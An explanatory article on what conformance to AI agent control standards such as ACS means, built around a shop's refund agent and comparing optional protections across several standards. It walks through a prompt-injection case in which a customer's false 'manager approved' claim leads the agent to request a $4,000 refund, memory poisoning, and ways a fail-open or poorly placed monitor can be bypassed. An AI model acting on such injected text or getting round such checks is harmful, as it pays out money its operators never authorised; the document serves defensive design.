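# What it means to comply with an agent safety standard whose strongest protections are optional

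## How a conformance claim is built

A conformance claim is a statement that a product or deployment meets the requirements of a named standard, and sometimes of a named level or profile within it. In 2025 and 2026, several groups published standards for controlling and securing AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending payments or running code. Some of these standards have a small set of core requirements that every conforming product must meet, but make stronger protections optional, such as cryptographic signatures, records of where data came from and inventories of components. A vendor can therefore truthfully claim conformance without any of the stronger protections. The value of such a claim depends on how the requirements are worded, who checked that the product or deployment meets them, and what the person relying on the claim takes it to mean.

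### A refund agent

Suppose a shop puts an AI system in charge of its customer messages. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The system, which runs on a large language model, reads the message, looks up the order, decides that the complaint qualifies for a refund, and sends $40 back to the customer's card without anyone at the shop approving the payment. The system is an agent because it acts through tools with limited human direction. A tool is any software the model can operate, which here includes the order database and the payment service. A tool call is one request to a tool, such as "refund order 1182, $40".

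*Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its counterparts in Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A refund agent already fits that advice poorly, since it moves money and reads personal data. It also reads messages from strangers, and the model might act on one containing the line "the manager has approved a refund of $4,000". A Microsoft developer post on the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a common way for agents to find and call tools) warns against treating a model's obedience to its instructions as a security boundary. It adds that MCP has no layer that decides, before a tool call runs, whether that call should go ahead.

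Hooks and Guardians fill that gap. A hook is a point in the agent's run at which its host, the software that runs the agent, reports an event and can wait for a decision. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) describes a callback that the host runs before an action, with details such as the tool, its arguments, the identity in use and the earlier turns of the conversation. Fogel writes for Pillar Security, a vendor that helped to found the Agent Control Standard (ACS), an open standard of May 2026. The Guardian is a separate component that receives the report and can permit the action, deny it, modify it, ask about it or defer it. In the shop's case, the host reports a refund of $4,000 on order 1182 and waits. The Guardian compares the amount with the order total and either denies the refund or reduces it to $40. A fixed rule about amounts applies in the same way however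 persuasive the customer's message was.

### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

A standard for such agents might contain three sentences: "The host MUST send every refund to the Guardian before paying it," "The host SHOULD sign its messages to the Guardian," and "The host MAY publish a list of the agent's components." *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), a memo of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) better known as RFC 2119, gave the capitalized words fixed meanings, which technical standards far beyond the IETF have adopted. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and MAY marks an item that is truly optional. SHOULD means that there may be valid reasons in particular circumstances to ignore the item, but the implementer has to understand and weigh the full implications first. *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017), the update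 known as RFC 8174, clarified that only the uppercase forms carry these meanings, so a lowercase "should" in the sentence about signing would have no defined force.

An implementer may skip anything marked SHOULD and still conform, given a good enough reason. The shop's vendor could leave out signatures because the host and the Guardian run on the same machine, and the product would still conform. Bradner's memo does not require the vendor to write the reason down or show it to anyone. Strictly, a vendor who left out signatures without thinking about it has not met the definition of SHOULD, but the product would be the same, and it is hard to see how a tester could tell the difference.

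RFC 2119's short security section warns that the effects of skipping a MUST or a SHOULD "may be very subtle", and it asks document authors to spell them out, because most implementers were not there for the discussions that produced the text. The memo also says to use imperatives sparingly, and only where products need them to work together or where they limit behaviour that could cause harm. An unauthorised refund is a harm, so an agent standard can follow this advice and still make protections against it mandatory. When a standard makes them optional, the reason is cost, speed of adoption or disagreement in the working group, not RFC 2119.

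Under Bradner's definition of MAY, a product that includes an option must be prepared to work with one that lacks it, and vice versa, perhaps with reduced functionality. The loss is trivial when the option is an image format, but when it is a signature, the better-protected product must be prepared to communicate with the less-protected one without it.

### Four ways to make a protection optional

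A few optional features can allow many different conformant behaviours. *QA Framework* (Dubost, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2005), the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) guidelines for editors of its own specifications, gives the example of XSLT 1.0, a language for transforming documents. XSLT 1.0 left implementers six separate yes-or-no choices about how to treat certain errors, so there were 64 possible conformant behaviours. The guidelines ask editors not to make a feature optional merely because the working group cannot agree about it. Where a standard does have optional protections, they have usually been arranged in one of four ways.

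**Ordered levels.** *Variability in Specifications* (Hazaël-Massieux and Rosenthal, 2005) defines levels as nested subsets of a technology. Each level includes everything in the one below and adds to it, and the highest covers the whole technology. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines use this structure, with levels A, AA and AAA. An agent standard could put the Guardian check at Level 1, a tamper-evident log (one in which later changes can be detected) at Level 2 and signatures at Level 3. A shop that hears "Level 2" would then know that the Guardian check is included. The drawback is that the order may not fit a shop's needs, since a shop that wants signatures but not the log must pay for both.

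With **free-standing profiles**, the vendor adds whichever bundles it likes to a core. Fogel describes ACS this way, with observability, a live component inventory, data lineage and signatures as layers that a deployment switches on over a small mandatory core. The refund agent could have signatures and no inventory, or an inventory and no signatures, and neither version would outrank the other. Five independent profiles allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, counting the bare core, compared with five possible claims under a five-level scheme, and every combination is "conformant". Hazaël-Massieux and Rosenthal would call most such bundles modules, since they keep "profile" for a subset tailored to one community of users. They also show that profiles can be levels in practice, as in the graphics format SVG, where the Tiny profile is nested in Basic and Basic in Full.

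**Lists of mandatory and optional controls.** Swift, which runs the messaging network that banks use for payments, gives its users one list of controls that all of them must implement and another that is advisory. Swift's *Reinforcing the security of the global banking system* explains that the company prioritized the mandatory controls to set a realistic goal for near-term gains. The 2026 version has 26 mandatory controls and 6 advisory ones, by Deloitte's count. Controls can move between the lists. According to usd's *Update to the SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework*, the control on data flows to a bank's back office became mandatory in 2026, as the previous year's version had announced. Swift can impose these requirements because every institution they apply to is its customer, whereas the publisher of an open agent standard has no such hold over the people who download it.

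Some requirements apply only when a risk condition is met. For example, a standard might require a human to approve refunds above $500. *ACGP-1000*, the core specification of a small protocol for governing agents while they run, makes the intervention (from a nudge up to a halt) depend on the agent's risk tier. These requirements are mandatory, but somebody has to assign the tier. If the vendor rates the refund agent low-risk because the average refund is $40, the stronger rule never applies, and the vendor's conformance claim is still true.

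A vendor who states only that a product is "conformant", without naming a level, profile or tier, has claimed the minimum. Dubost and colleagues therefore recommend that a standard supply wording for claims that includes the title, version and date of the standard, the product and its version, the kind of conformance, and the date of the claim. They also recommend attaching a completed checklist of which features the product has. A "yes" on that checklist records that the vendor built the feature, but not that anyone tested it.

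### Conformance, certification, assurance and the law

Dubost and colleagues define conformance as the fulfilment of specified requirements by a product, process or service. Something can therefore conform even if nobody has checked it. The standard vocabulary for checking comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint document of two international standards bodies. It defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements.

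The same document expressly excludes "compliance" from its scope, a word many people use for obeying the law. Legal compliance is different from meeting a standard. A refund agent could meet every line of a security standard and still break consumer law by refusing refunds that customers are entitled to.

Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lay out how assessment proceeds. Someone examines the object and gathers evidence, for example from a test, an inspection or an audit. Someone then decides whether the evidence shows that the object meets the requirements. If it does, an attestation follows, which is the issue of a statement to that effect, and later surveillance may confirm that the statement still holds. The name of the attestation depends on who issues it:

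- A first party provides the object, or is the object. The refund agent's vendor is one, and so is a consultant who audits the agent on the vendor's behalf and under its control. A first-party attestation is a *declaration*.
- A second party has a user's interest in the object, as the shop does. ISO/IEC also places purchasing agencies and some regulators here, which may surprise anyone who thinks of a regulator as a neutral outsider. Second-party attestation has no special name.
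- A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Its attestation is a *certification*, unless it concerns the competence of an assessment body, in which case it is an *accreditation*.

An unchecked claim on a vendor's website and a laboratory's certificate may refer to the same requirements but differ greatly in how much evidence supports them. ISO/IEC notes that such statements of conformity convey assurance but do not by themselves provide contractual or other legal guarantees.

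Assurance means justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system has a stated property, and it matters which property. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a buyer who wants confidence that a coffee pot is electrically safe. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element does not meet that objective, however good the laboratory. Similarly, if an independent laboratory certifies that the refund agent sends every refund to its Guardian, the shop gains real assurance about that, but none about whether the Guardian's rules are sensible or, if log protection is in a profile that the vendor did not adopt, whether someone could rewrite the log afterwards.

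### Compliance theatre

Critics of security standards often call them theatre. Kashyap (2026), in *If an AI agent is attesting your controls, who's attesting the agent?*, an opinion piece for TechRadar, carries a summary that calls for security governance in place of "compliance-driven security theatre". The image comes from the security technologist Bruce Schneier, who in *Beyond Fear* (2003) used "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer while doing little or nothing to make them safer. (Schneier later allowed that some theatre is useful, when people are more frightened than the facts warrant.)

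Sociologists had described the organisational side of this much earlier. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures partly because others expect them and treat organisations that have them as legitimate. When the structures interfere with daily work, organisations keep them but let the work diverge from them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditors, who often cannot examine an activity itself, examine the system of controls around it. Organisations then learn to produce things that auditors can examine. Power called the results rituals of verification.

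In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling, a distinction that is useful for agents. In the first, practice doesn't follow policy. The shop declares that a Guardian reviews all refunds, but store credit goes through a second tool that has no hook. In the second, people follow the policy, but it doesn't serve its purpose. Every refund goes to the Guardian, which keeps a flawless record, but fraud continues as before because the Guardian's rules approve any request with a plausible story. Nobody has lied in the second case, and an assessor who checks only that the Guardian and the record exist would pass it.

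Compliance theatre is activity that satisfies a standard's form and reassures others without a matching gain in protection. It can happen without bad intent. A relying party, meaning anyone who acts on the claim, can test for it by asking whether the claim changes either what the system does or what a relying party can verify. If it changes either one, it is not theatre. Suppose one vendor adds a Guardian check in order to conform, and its agent stops paying out $4,000 on a $40 kettle. A second vendor has run such a check for years, so its agent behaves as before, but it now gives the shop a signed log that the shop can verify. A third connects a Guardian that allows everything, keeps an unsigned log on its own server and puts a badge on its website. If the core requires only a connected Guardian and a log, all three conform, but the third vendor's compliance is theatre because it changes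 neither the agent's behaviour nor what the shop can verify.

Answers to the test come in degrees, and a small gain that a vendor advertises as a large one is still partly theatre. It also helps to define "does" precisely. IETF's *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), an Internet-Draft, distinguishes between receiving a control instruction, the outcome of enforcing it, and its observed effect. For the shop, these are the Guardian's refusal reaching the host, the host blocking the call, and no $4,000 payment appearing on the bank statement. The shop cares about the last, but a log of messages received may prove only the first.

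### From the text to the courtroom

Several steps lie between the standard's text and the protection of the shop's money. The standard sets out what the vendor must build. When the host and the Guardian connect, they select which optional protections to use, and they may select fewer than both support. Someone may or may not check the vendor's claim of conformance. A buyer who sees the standard named in a brochure may infer more than the vendor claimed. A contract or purchasing rule that names a particular profile makes it mandatory for that sale, even though the standard leaves it optional. If the money still goes missing, a court or regulator may have to decide what the vendor promised by making the claim, and to whom.

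## What the Agent Control Standard requires and what it leaves optional

ACS began inside Zenity, an AI security startup whose co-founder and chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, is one of the standard's creators. Pillar Security is another founding contributor. Version 0.1.0 was released under the permissive MIT licence at a Zenity event in San Francisco on 27 May 2026. A month later, Montenegro (2026) judged in *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*, an analyst's note for the Futurum Group, that the project still centred on a single vendor. In September 2026 the project announced its donation to OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software security risks. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* page now describes it as an open foundation for controls that work across agent frameworks.

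The launch announcement *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*, as copied by 01net, describes ACS as a layer that turns regulatory requirements into technical controls that security teams can verify. How much they can verify depends heavily on which parts of the standard a deployment adopts.

What the standard requires also depends on the date of the text. A draft of the Agent Control Standard from 9 May 2026 left every kind of message signature out of its mandatory core. By mid-June the core required a basic signature, and a secure connection did not satisfy that requirement. A reviewer pointed this out in response to the code in *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations* (bar-capsule, 2026), which proposed adapters, small programs that connect existing agents to a Guardian. The stronger, public-key signatures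 remain optional. The draft and the June text agree on most other points.

### The core

Every conformant deployment must implement a bundle called ACS-Core, which starts with a handshake. Before the agent does any work, the host sends the Guardian a message listing the profiles it supports, and the Guardian replies with the profiles it accepts. The Guardian may refuse a host that lacks a profile the Guardian's policy needs. In bar-capsule's implementation, the reply also sets how far apart the host's and Guardian's clocks may be, five minutes by default, and what the host should do if no decision arrives.

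After that, each message follows JSON-RPC 2.0, a simple format for calling a function on another machine. Each message carries a unique ID, a timestamp, the ACS version, and metadata that identifies the agent and the session.

A host must report at least six kinds of event. For the refund agent, these are the start of the session, the customer's message (or another trigger, such as a scheduled job), each tool call before it runs, each tool's result, the agent's reply, and the end of the session. The Guardian can stop a payment only at the hook before the tool call, because the money has already been sent by the time the result is reported.

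ACS defines sixteen hooks. Nine are SHOULD items, which a host should implement when it can observe the relevant event. They cover the start and end of each turn, the moments before and after the host condenses a long conversation, the start and stop of a subagent (a second agent that the first gives part of its work), searches of a knowledge source, and reads from and writes to memory.

The memory and subagent hooks are important even though they are optional. Suppose a customer talks the refund agent into saving a note that this customer always gets full refunds without questions. With the memory hooks, the Guardian can reject the note when the agent tries to save it, or withhold it when the agent tries to read it a week later. Without them, the Guardian receives only a refund request that looks like any other. If the agent hands a case to a subagent, the Guardian can't refuse the handover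 unless the host has the subagent hooks. The reviewer found this gap in bar-capsule's first version, which let subagents start without evaluation. The example Guardian now blocks subagents unless the operator allows them, but the test suite that bar-capsule wrote for the core in June still covers only the six mandatory kinds of event.

The Guardian can allow, deny, modify, ask or defer, and it must give reasons for every decision except allow. A decision to modify must also include the changes, and a decision to ask or defer must include the details of the question or deferral. When the Guardian reduces the $4,000 refund to $40, its decision includes the new amount, and the host has to apply it.

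The core also requires a session record, and each step adds an entry to it. A rolling hash links each entry to the one before. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and any change to the data produces a completely different fingerprint. The record can optionally include an Intent, which states the session's purpose and can't be changed once set.

Replay protection stops someone from capturing a valid request and sending it again. The Guardian must reject a request whose ID it has already received in that session, or whose timestamp falls outside the agreed window. At first, bar-capsule's example Guardian kept the IDs only in memory, so each restart erased them and any recent request could be replayed. A later fix saved the IDs to disk. The rule protects only the channel between host and Guardian, so it doesn't stop an attacker who can send a copied refund order straight to the payment service.

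The remaining requirements are a ping that the host uses to check that the Guardian is running, and a way to wrap MCP traffic in ACS messages. A proposal that was open in June 2026 would relax ping, wrapped MCP and the modify decision from MUST to SHOULD. If it passes, a host could conform even if it cannot apply a changed amount. On such a host, the shop's Guardian could block the $4,000 refund but not reduce it to $40.

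### When the Guardian does not answer

Under section 6.4 of the specification, the agent must wait for the Guardian's decision up to the negotiated timeout and must apply it. According to bar-capsule, the agent proceeds by default if no decision arrives. Under the same section, the agent also "records every fail-open proceed as an audit event". A reviewer quotes section 6.4 in the discussion of *Identity Initial Overview and Big Picture* (evabenn, 2026), a proposed ACS document on agent identity.

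ACS fails open by default. If the Guardian crashes, the agent still pays the $4,000, and the log shows that it did so without a decision from the Guardian. A shop may prefer this because it doesn't want all its customer service to stop whenever one component does, but that reason is weak for a tool that moves money. Failing open also lets anyone who can overload the Guardian switch off the check. A deployment can fail closed instead, but the core doesn't require it, so a buyer can't tell from the label "ACS-conformant" which way a product fails.

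The changes to bar-capsule's adapters show how unsettled the choice is. The adapters failed closed at first, then bar-capsule changed them to fail open, the specification's default. It later wrote an installer for Claude Code that makes the hooks before tool calls and on user messages fail closed again, while hooks that only observe still fail open. That is stricter than the standard, and probably what most organizations would want.

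A decision can also be lost when the Guardian does reply. In the first version, the adapters for two coding tools, Claude Code and Cursor, treated any verdict they did not recognise as permission to continue. They did this even when the operator had chosen to fail closed, because that setting applied only when the Guardian was unreachable. A typo in the Guardian's verdict would have released the refund. bar-capsule fixed this and added a cause to each audit event, so that an operator can tell an outage from a bad signature. However, the host writes these events, so for refunds that no Guardian checked, the shop relies on records from the same system that made the payment.

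### The six profiles

The draft describes six profiles on top of the core, and each lets someone prevent or prove something different.

With ACS-Trace, the deployment sends a record of every supported step and every decision to the security team's existing monitoring systems, in at least one of two common formats, OpenTelemetry and OCSF. Tracing doesn't stop a refund by itself, and the standard forbids trace events from blocking enforcement. But it puts a second copy of events outside the Guardian and lets the shop notice patterns that no single decision reveals, such as forty small refunds to one card in an hour.

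ACS-Inspect adds an inventory, which the standard calls an Agent Bill of Materials. At the start of a session, before any customer content arrives, the host sends the Guardian a list of the agent's models, tools, MCP servers, knowledge sources, memory stores and peer agents. The entry for a model must include its version, provider and network address. The Guardian can refuse a session that contains a banned component, and an auditor can later look up which model was handling refunds that day. The host compiles the list, so it proves only what the host declared.

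Because agents can change their components while they run, ACS-Inspect-Dynamic requires the host to report each change, which the Guardian can block. Plain Inspect involves only a single snapshot of the components. Under the draft, a deployment that silently swaps components mid-session "is not Inspect-conformant for that session", but the Guardian cannot detect the swap from the earlier snapshot alone.

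ACS-Provenance labels a piece of data with an ID, its origin and, where applicable, the data it was derived from. A Guardian can then treat a figure from the order database differently from the same figure in a customer's email. According to the draft, several defences against manipulated agents depend on this idea, including the research systems FIDES and CaMeL. These defences restrict what untrusted data can influence.

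The ACS-Crypto profile requires support for public-key signatures, which can show whether the host or the Guardian wrote a message. The core's signature, HMAC-SHA256, is a code that both compute from the message and a shared secret. It prevents anyone without the secret from forging a message, but either of the two could have produced any given message. A public-key signature is made with a private key that only one side holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The profile requires support for ML-DSA-65, an algorithm designed to withstand quantum computers, and recommends SLH-DSA-128s as a backup of a different design. The wording "MUST support" doesn't require a public-key signature on every message, so a careful buyer would ask which messages have one in practice.

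The last profile, ACS-Audit, requires one more field in each entry of the session record, a hash of the request itself. Without this hash, the record may not cover the amount of a refund.

### Forty-eight conformant declarations

A deployment declares each profile independently of the others. Trace, Provenance, Crypto and Audit can each be present or absent, and Inspect can be absent, plain or dynamic. This gives 2⁴ × 3 = 48 possible declarations, all of which conform to the standard. They range from a coding tool that declares only the core to a high-assurance deployment that declares all seven names.

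The count understates how much hosts can vary, because the nine SHOULD hooks belong to no profile. The host and Guardian negotiate them separately in the handshake. If each hook could be included or left out independently, there would be 2⁹ = 512 combinations of hooks for every declaration, or 24,576 in total. A host can therefore declare every profile in the standard and still send the Guardian nothing about what the agent writes to memory. The choice between failing open and failing closed is also outside the profiles.

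A deployment must implement Inspect if its Guardian's policy depends on the inventory, for instance because the policy bans a particular model. Because this depends on the deployment's own policy, the requirement doesn't apply to a vendor who writes no such rule.

### What the hash chain commits to

The session record resembles a ledger in which every line depends on the line above. bar-capsule's code gives the formula. If e₃ is the entry for the third step and h₂ is the hash after the second, then

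h₃ = SHA-256( JCS(e₃) ‖ h₂ )

SHA-256 is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two pieces end to end. JCS is a rule for writing structured data in exactly one way, so two computers hash the same bytes. If someone later changes e₂, h₂ and every hash after it change. An auditor with a trustworthy copy of the final hash can recompute the chain and find the alteration.

However, the chain covers only what is in the entries, and under the core an entry may hold only metadata about the step. For the refund, it might read "tool call request, ID 7f2c, 14:02:10, allow". The request with that ID, which says "refund order 1182, $4,000", is a separate message. If an employee of the vendor edits the saved request to read $40 to hide the mistake, the entry is still correct and every hash still matches, because the amount was never hashed. The chain proves only that the Guardian allowed a tool call request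 with that ID at 14:02:10, not how much the refund was for.

ACS-Audit closes this gap with a second hash, taken over the content of the request:

q₃ = SHA-256( JCS(request₃) )

The host or Guardian adds q₃, the hash of the request, to entry e₃ before hashing the entry. If the employee changes $4,000 to $40 in the saved request, it no longer produces q₃. If the employee also changes q₃ to match, e₃ changes, and so do h₃ and every later hash. The amount cannot be read from q₃, so somebody must also keep the original request for the auditor to compare. The q₃ field is a SHOULD item in the core, so some core-only deployments will have it, but a buyer cannot tell which from the declaration.

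Even with the request hash, whoever controls the whole record can change the amount, recompute every later hash and produce a chain that looks intact. To expose the change, someone else must hold an earlier copy of the hash. In bar-capsule's version, the Guardian returns the current hash with each reply, so if different companies run the host and the Guardian, each can expose a rewrite by the other. If the vendor runs both, the shop needs its own copy of the hash, saved at the time of the transaction.

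Public-key signatures also let an auditor confirm who issued a decision. With the shared secret, an auditor who finds an "allow" for the refund cannot tell whether the Guardian issued it or the host made it up afterwards. The auditor also needs the secret to check the message, and could then have forged it too. A public-key signature ties the decision to the Guardian's private key, and the auditor can check it without being able to forge it.

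The request hash is still necessary when requests are signed. The host's signature covers the whole message, including the amount, but whoever holds the host's key can sign a second version with the same ID and a smaller amount, and a chain of metadata would fit either version. Auditors worry about precisely those people who have both the key and an interest in the outcome, so Crypto and Audit are much more useful together than apart.

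### The refund agent, run twice

Suppose the shop allows refunds above the order total if a manager has approved them in the order system. The refund tool takes an order number, an amount and an approval field. A customer with a broken $40 kettle writes that a manager has approved a $4,000 refund. The model treats this as true, and the agent requests $4,000 with the approval field set to "yes".

In the first run, the deployment implements only the core. The Guardian receives the customer's message, the order lookup and its result, and then the refund request. Its rule permits large refunds with approval, and the request gives "yes" for approval, so the Guardian allows the payment. Nothing in the request shows that the "yes" came from the customer. The Guardian still had enough information to refuse, because the order record contained no approval and a more careful rule could have checked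 it.

In the second run, the deployment uses every profile. The Guardian first receives the inventory and confirms that the shop has accepted the model and the refund tool. The refund request now carries a label showing that the approval came from the customer's message. The Guardian's rule accepts approvals only from the order system, so the Guardian denies the refund.

This depends on the host labelling the field accurately. A language model combines everything it has read, so the host may be unable to tell which sentence led to the "yes". A cautious host would label the field as derived from both the message and the order record, and the Guardian might then block even genuine approvals. It would be cleaner for ordinary software to copy the approval from the order system without passing it through the model. The profile lets the Guardian check for that design, but the vendor still has to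 build it.

For the auditor's visit a month later, suppose the Guardian's rule ignored the labels and the money went out in both runs. Suppose also that the shop kept its own copy of the final hash and the vendor kept the messages.

| The auditor asks | Core only | Every profile, with signatures in use |
|---|---|---|
| In what order did the reported steps happen? | The chain shows the order | The chain shows the order, and the trace provides a second copy |
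| Did the Guardian allow the refund? | The record says so, but the host could have forged the message | The Guardian's signature ties the decision to its key |
| Was the amount $4,000? | The chain cannot show it, unless the host added the recommended request hash | The saved request must match the hash in the chain |
| Where did the approval come from? | The auditor has to work it out from the saved messages | The label points to the customer's message |
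| Which model was running? | The record need not include it | The inventory lists it, along with changes during the session |
| Did the shop authorise this particular refund? | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row is Montenegro's main criticism of ACS. A person authorises a goal, such as "deal with complaints", and the agent works out the actions. Nobody records permission for each action, so no control can check for that permission when the agent acts, however many profiles are in use. Montenegro grants that a precisely defined goal narrows the gap, because an auditor can compare the log with it afterwards, and that many agents now in production are closer to fixed workflows than to open-ended agents. The refund agent is one of the easier cases, because an auditor can apply a goal like "refund faulty goods up to the order total" in a way that isn't possible with "keep customers happy".

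The Agent Control Standard (ACS) also has a gap in identifying who is behind an action. According to evabenn's overview, one task may pass from a user through an orchestrating agent, a subagent and a tool to an outside service, and people often cannot reconstruct this chain afterwards. The overview calls for a signed record that names each link and that every participant can verify. In June 2026 it still listed the ACS solution as "Pending".

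### The reason for the layers, and the state of the software

According to the draft, profiles let a small host "ship a useful subset of ACS quickly", while a more capable one adds observability, an inventory or stronger cryptography without changing the message format. Fogel gives much the same reason. Because the format is shared, a vendor who starts with the core can add provenance later by filling in extra fields, and the Guardian at the other end does not need a new protocol. This does not establish whether vendors who start small actually add more.

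Speed of adoption is a good reason to leave Trace, Inspect and Provenance out of the core, since all three take substantial engineering, but it is a less convincing reason to leave out the request hash. The core now requires a basic signature, so the host and Guardian already put messages into canonical form and run them through SHA-256. One more hash per request adds very little work and makes the record cover the amount of a refund.

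The project's roadmap appears to leave for later versions some features that the standard already requires. In a July 2026 copy of its introductory page, the Agent Control Standard schedules a sample Guardian for version 1 and the requirements for the three inventory formats (CycloneDX, SPDX and SWID) for version 2. Version 3 is to add deny and modify operations to MCP and to A2A, a protocol agents use to talk to each other, along with an agent that supports both. Yet the core has required all five decisions, including deny and modify, since version 0.1.0, and Inspect already requires output in one of the three formats. The mismatch is partly explained by the fact that version 3 concerns changes to MCP and A2A themselves, which an ACS host does not need in order to block a tool call. The roadmap may also be older than the conformance text. Either way, the standard set requirements before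 the project had a finished implementation to show that they were workable.

Montenegro wrote in late June that the reference implementation was still on the roadmap and that three major agent frameworks, LangGraph, AutoGen and the Claude Agent SDK, had no native support for the standard. bar-capsule's adapters were the project's attempt to add support to Claude Code, Cursor and NVIDIA's Agent Toolkit through configuration alone. The first version passed all 40 automated tests, but the reviewer found that the adapters did not use the standard's message format. The example Guardian had the same error, so the adapters worked with it, but a Guardian that followed the specification would have rejected every request.

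A later trial with a live model exposed a worse fault in the NVIDIA adapter. The adapter sent tool calls to the Guardian with an empty list of arguments, and it dropped any changes the Guardian ordered. In the shop's case, the Guardian would have received a refund request with no amount. If it had set the amount to $40, the agent would still have paid $4,000. bar-capsule corrected both faults and added tests that check messages against the published format.

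The corrected adapters still fall short of the core as written. bar-capsule's documentation describes passing the test suite as meeting the core "minus full Wrapped MCP". The specification also lets a Guardian deny or change the agent's reply to the customer, but none of the three adapters can enforce this because the frameworks report the reply too late or in a form that can't be blocked. An earlier version of the Cursor adapter filled several required fields with invented values that were correctly formatted but meaningless. bar-capsule removed those values and dropped the hook for the end of a subagent's work, because Cursor cannot supply the final hash it needs, commenting that "fabricating it is worse than omitting the hook". That hook is a SHOULD item, so the adapter has the same claim to conformance without it as it would with an invented hash.

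## Where other agent standards draw the line

In the first half of 2026, companies, individuals and industry bodies published several rivals to ACS, other standards for controlling agents whose lowest levels differ greatly. One requires a conformant refund agent to block a $4,000 payment when its checking software breaks down, while another requires it to let the payment through unless somebody has changed the default.

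### The documents and their authors

Four of the documents specify software that does a Guardian's job. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* sets out three ordered levels for its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT). Baseline has six requirements, Standard adds six more, and Advanced adds another five. Herman Errico developed Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) at Vanta, which sells compliance software. Errico's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (2026) divides it into Core, with six requirements, and Extended, with nine. *AARTS* (2026), a draft from Gen Digital, which owns Norton and Avast, has Basic, Standard and Comprehensive levels. The *ACR Runtime Control Plane Standard*, published by runtimecontrol.io, has three numbered levels.

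OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (APTS) covers agents that attack computer systems, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. It has 173 requirements in three tiers, and all 72 requirements in Tier 1 are MUSTs. OWASP's *AI Security Verification Standard* (AISVS) also has three levels, but it covers AI applications in general, so a product can meet it without being an agent.

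Two more documents define formats, and neither includes checks on an agent's actions. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a format for evidence records attested by a computer's hardware. The Agent Definition Language (ADL) is a format for machine-readable descriptions of agents.

Most of these documents come from one author or one company, and few show much sign of use. *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance* (Errico, 2026) reports that AARM's registry of builders had 42 companies at the end of April, three of which had achieved conformance. AARM's GitHub repository has 47 stars, which are roughly bookmarks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, now runs the project, and its *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* page lists Errico as one of four co-chairs. *Agent Definition Language (ADL)* (Nederveld, 2026) is an individual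 submission to the IETF, which anyone may make, and the draft expired in September 2026. TRACE comes from OPAQUE, a vendor of the technology it depends on, though AMD, Intel and Microsoft support it and the Linux Foundation took over its governance in August. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) reports that developers downloaded TRACE's library nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks. Automated build systems also download libraries, so that figure doesn't measure deployments.

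The table therefore shows several views of what a minimum should contain, and gives little evidence of common practice. Each entry gives the lowest level that requires the protection. A dash means the published levels do not name the protection.

| Standard, version and date | Check before the action | Blocks if the check fails | Least privilege | Cryptographic identity | Tamper-evident log | Memory and subagent checks | Hardware evidence |
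|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS 0.1.0, May 2026 | Core | No, open by default | – | Shared secret in core, public key in a profile | Core | SHOULD | – |
| Microsoft's AGT 1.0, as of June 2026 | Baseline | Baseline | Advanced, in part | Standard | Baseline | Standard, delegation only | Advanced |
| Errico's AARM 1.0, February 2026 | Core | Core | SHOULD, in Extended | Core | Core | – | – |
| *AARTS* 0.1 draft, 24 February 2026 | Basic, for six kinds of tool | No, open by default | Comprehensive, for subagents | – | – | Comprehensive | – |
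| *ACR Runtime Control Plane Standard* 1.0.1, 29 March 2026 | Level 2 | Level 2 | – | Level 2 | High-risk events only | – | – |
| OWASP's APTS 0.1.0, 26 April 2026 | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 1, as a list of permitted actions | – | Tier 1 | Tier 2, with memory a SHOULD | – |
| TRACE, introduced June 2026 | – | – | – | – | Always | – | Always |
| Nederveld's ADL draft 02, 18 March 2026 | – | – | Optional declaration | Optional declaration | – | – | – |

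### Interception before execution

AGT and AARM have nearly the same rule. AGT's Baseline requires the software to intercept every tool call before it runs, and forbids any path around the check. AARM's first Core requirement covers every action the agent starts. Errico writes that a system without it "provides no meaningful runtime guarantee".

What "every" covers depends on where the interceptor sits. Errico (2026) compares four positions in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, the paper that introduced the standard. A gateway on the network catches each call made over a tool protocol such as MCP, but misses calls the agent makes directly to the payment company's web address. Code inside the agent's program has the most information about the conversation, but misses any tool that a developer forgot to connect. A monitor in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system,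 is the hardest to evade, but it detects only that the agent opened an encrypted connection to the payment company and cannot distinguish $40 from $4,000. Errico therefore bars vendors from claiming conformance on kernel monitoring alone. The fourth position is a hook supplied by the company that hosts the agent, and the shop has to trust that company to have put the hook on every path.

AGT's own levels seem to have the same difficulty. Baseline forbids bypasses for all tool calls, yet Standard has a separate rule against ungoverned MCP calls, and the MCP test file belongs to Standard. A product could therefore pass all the Baseline tests without being tested on an MCP call.

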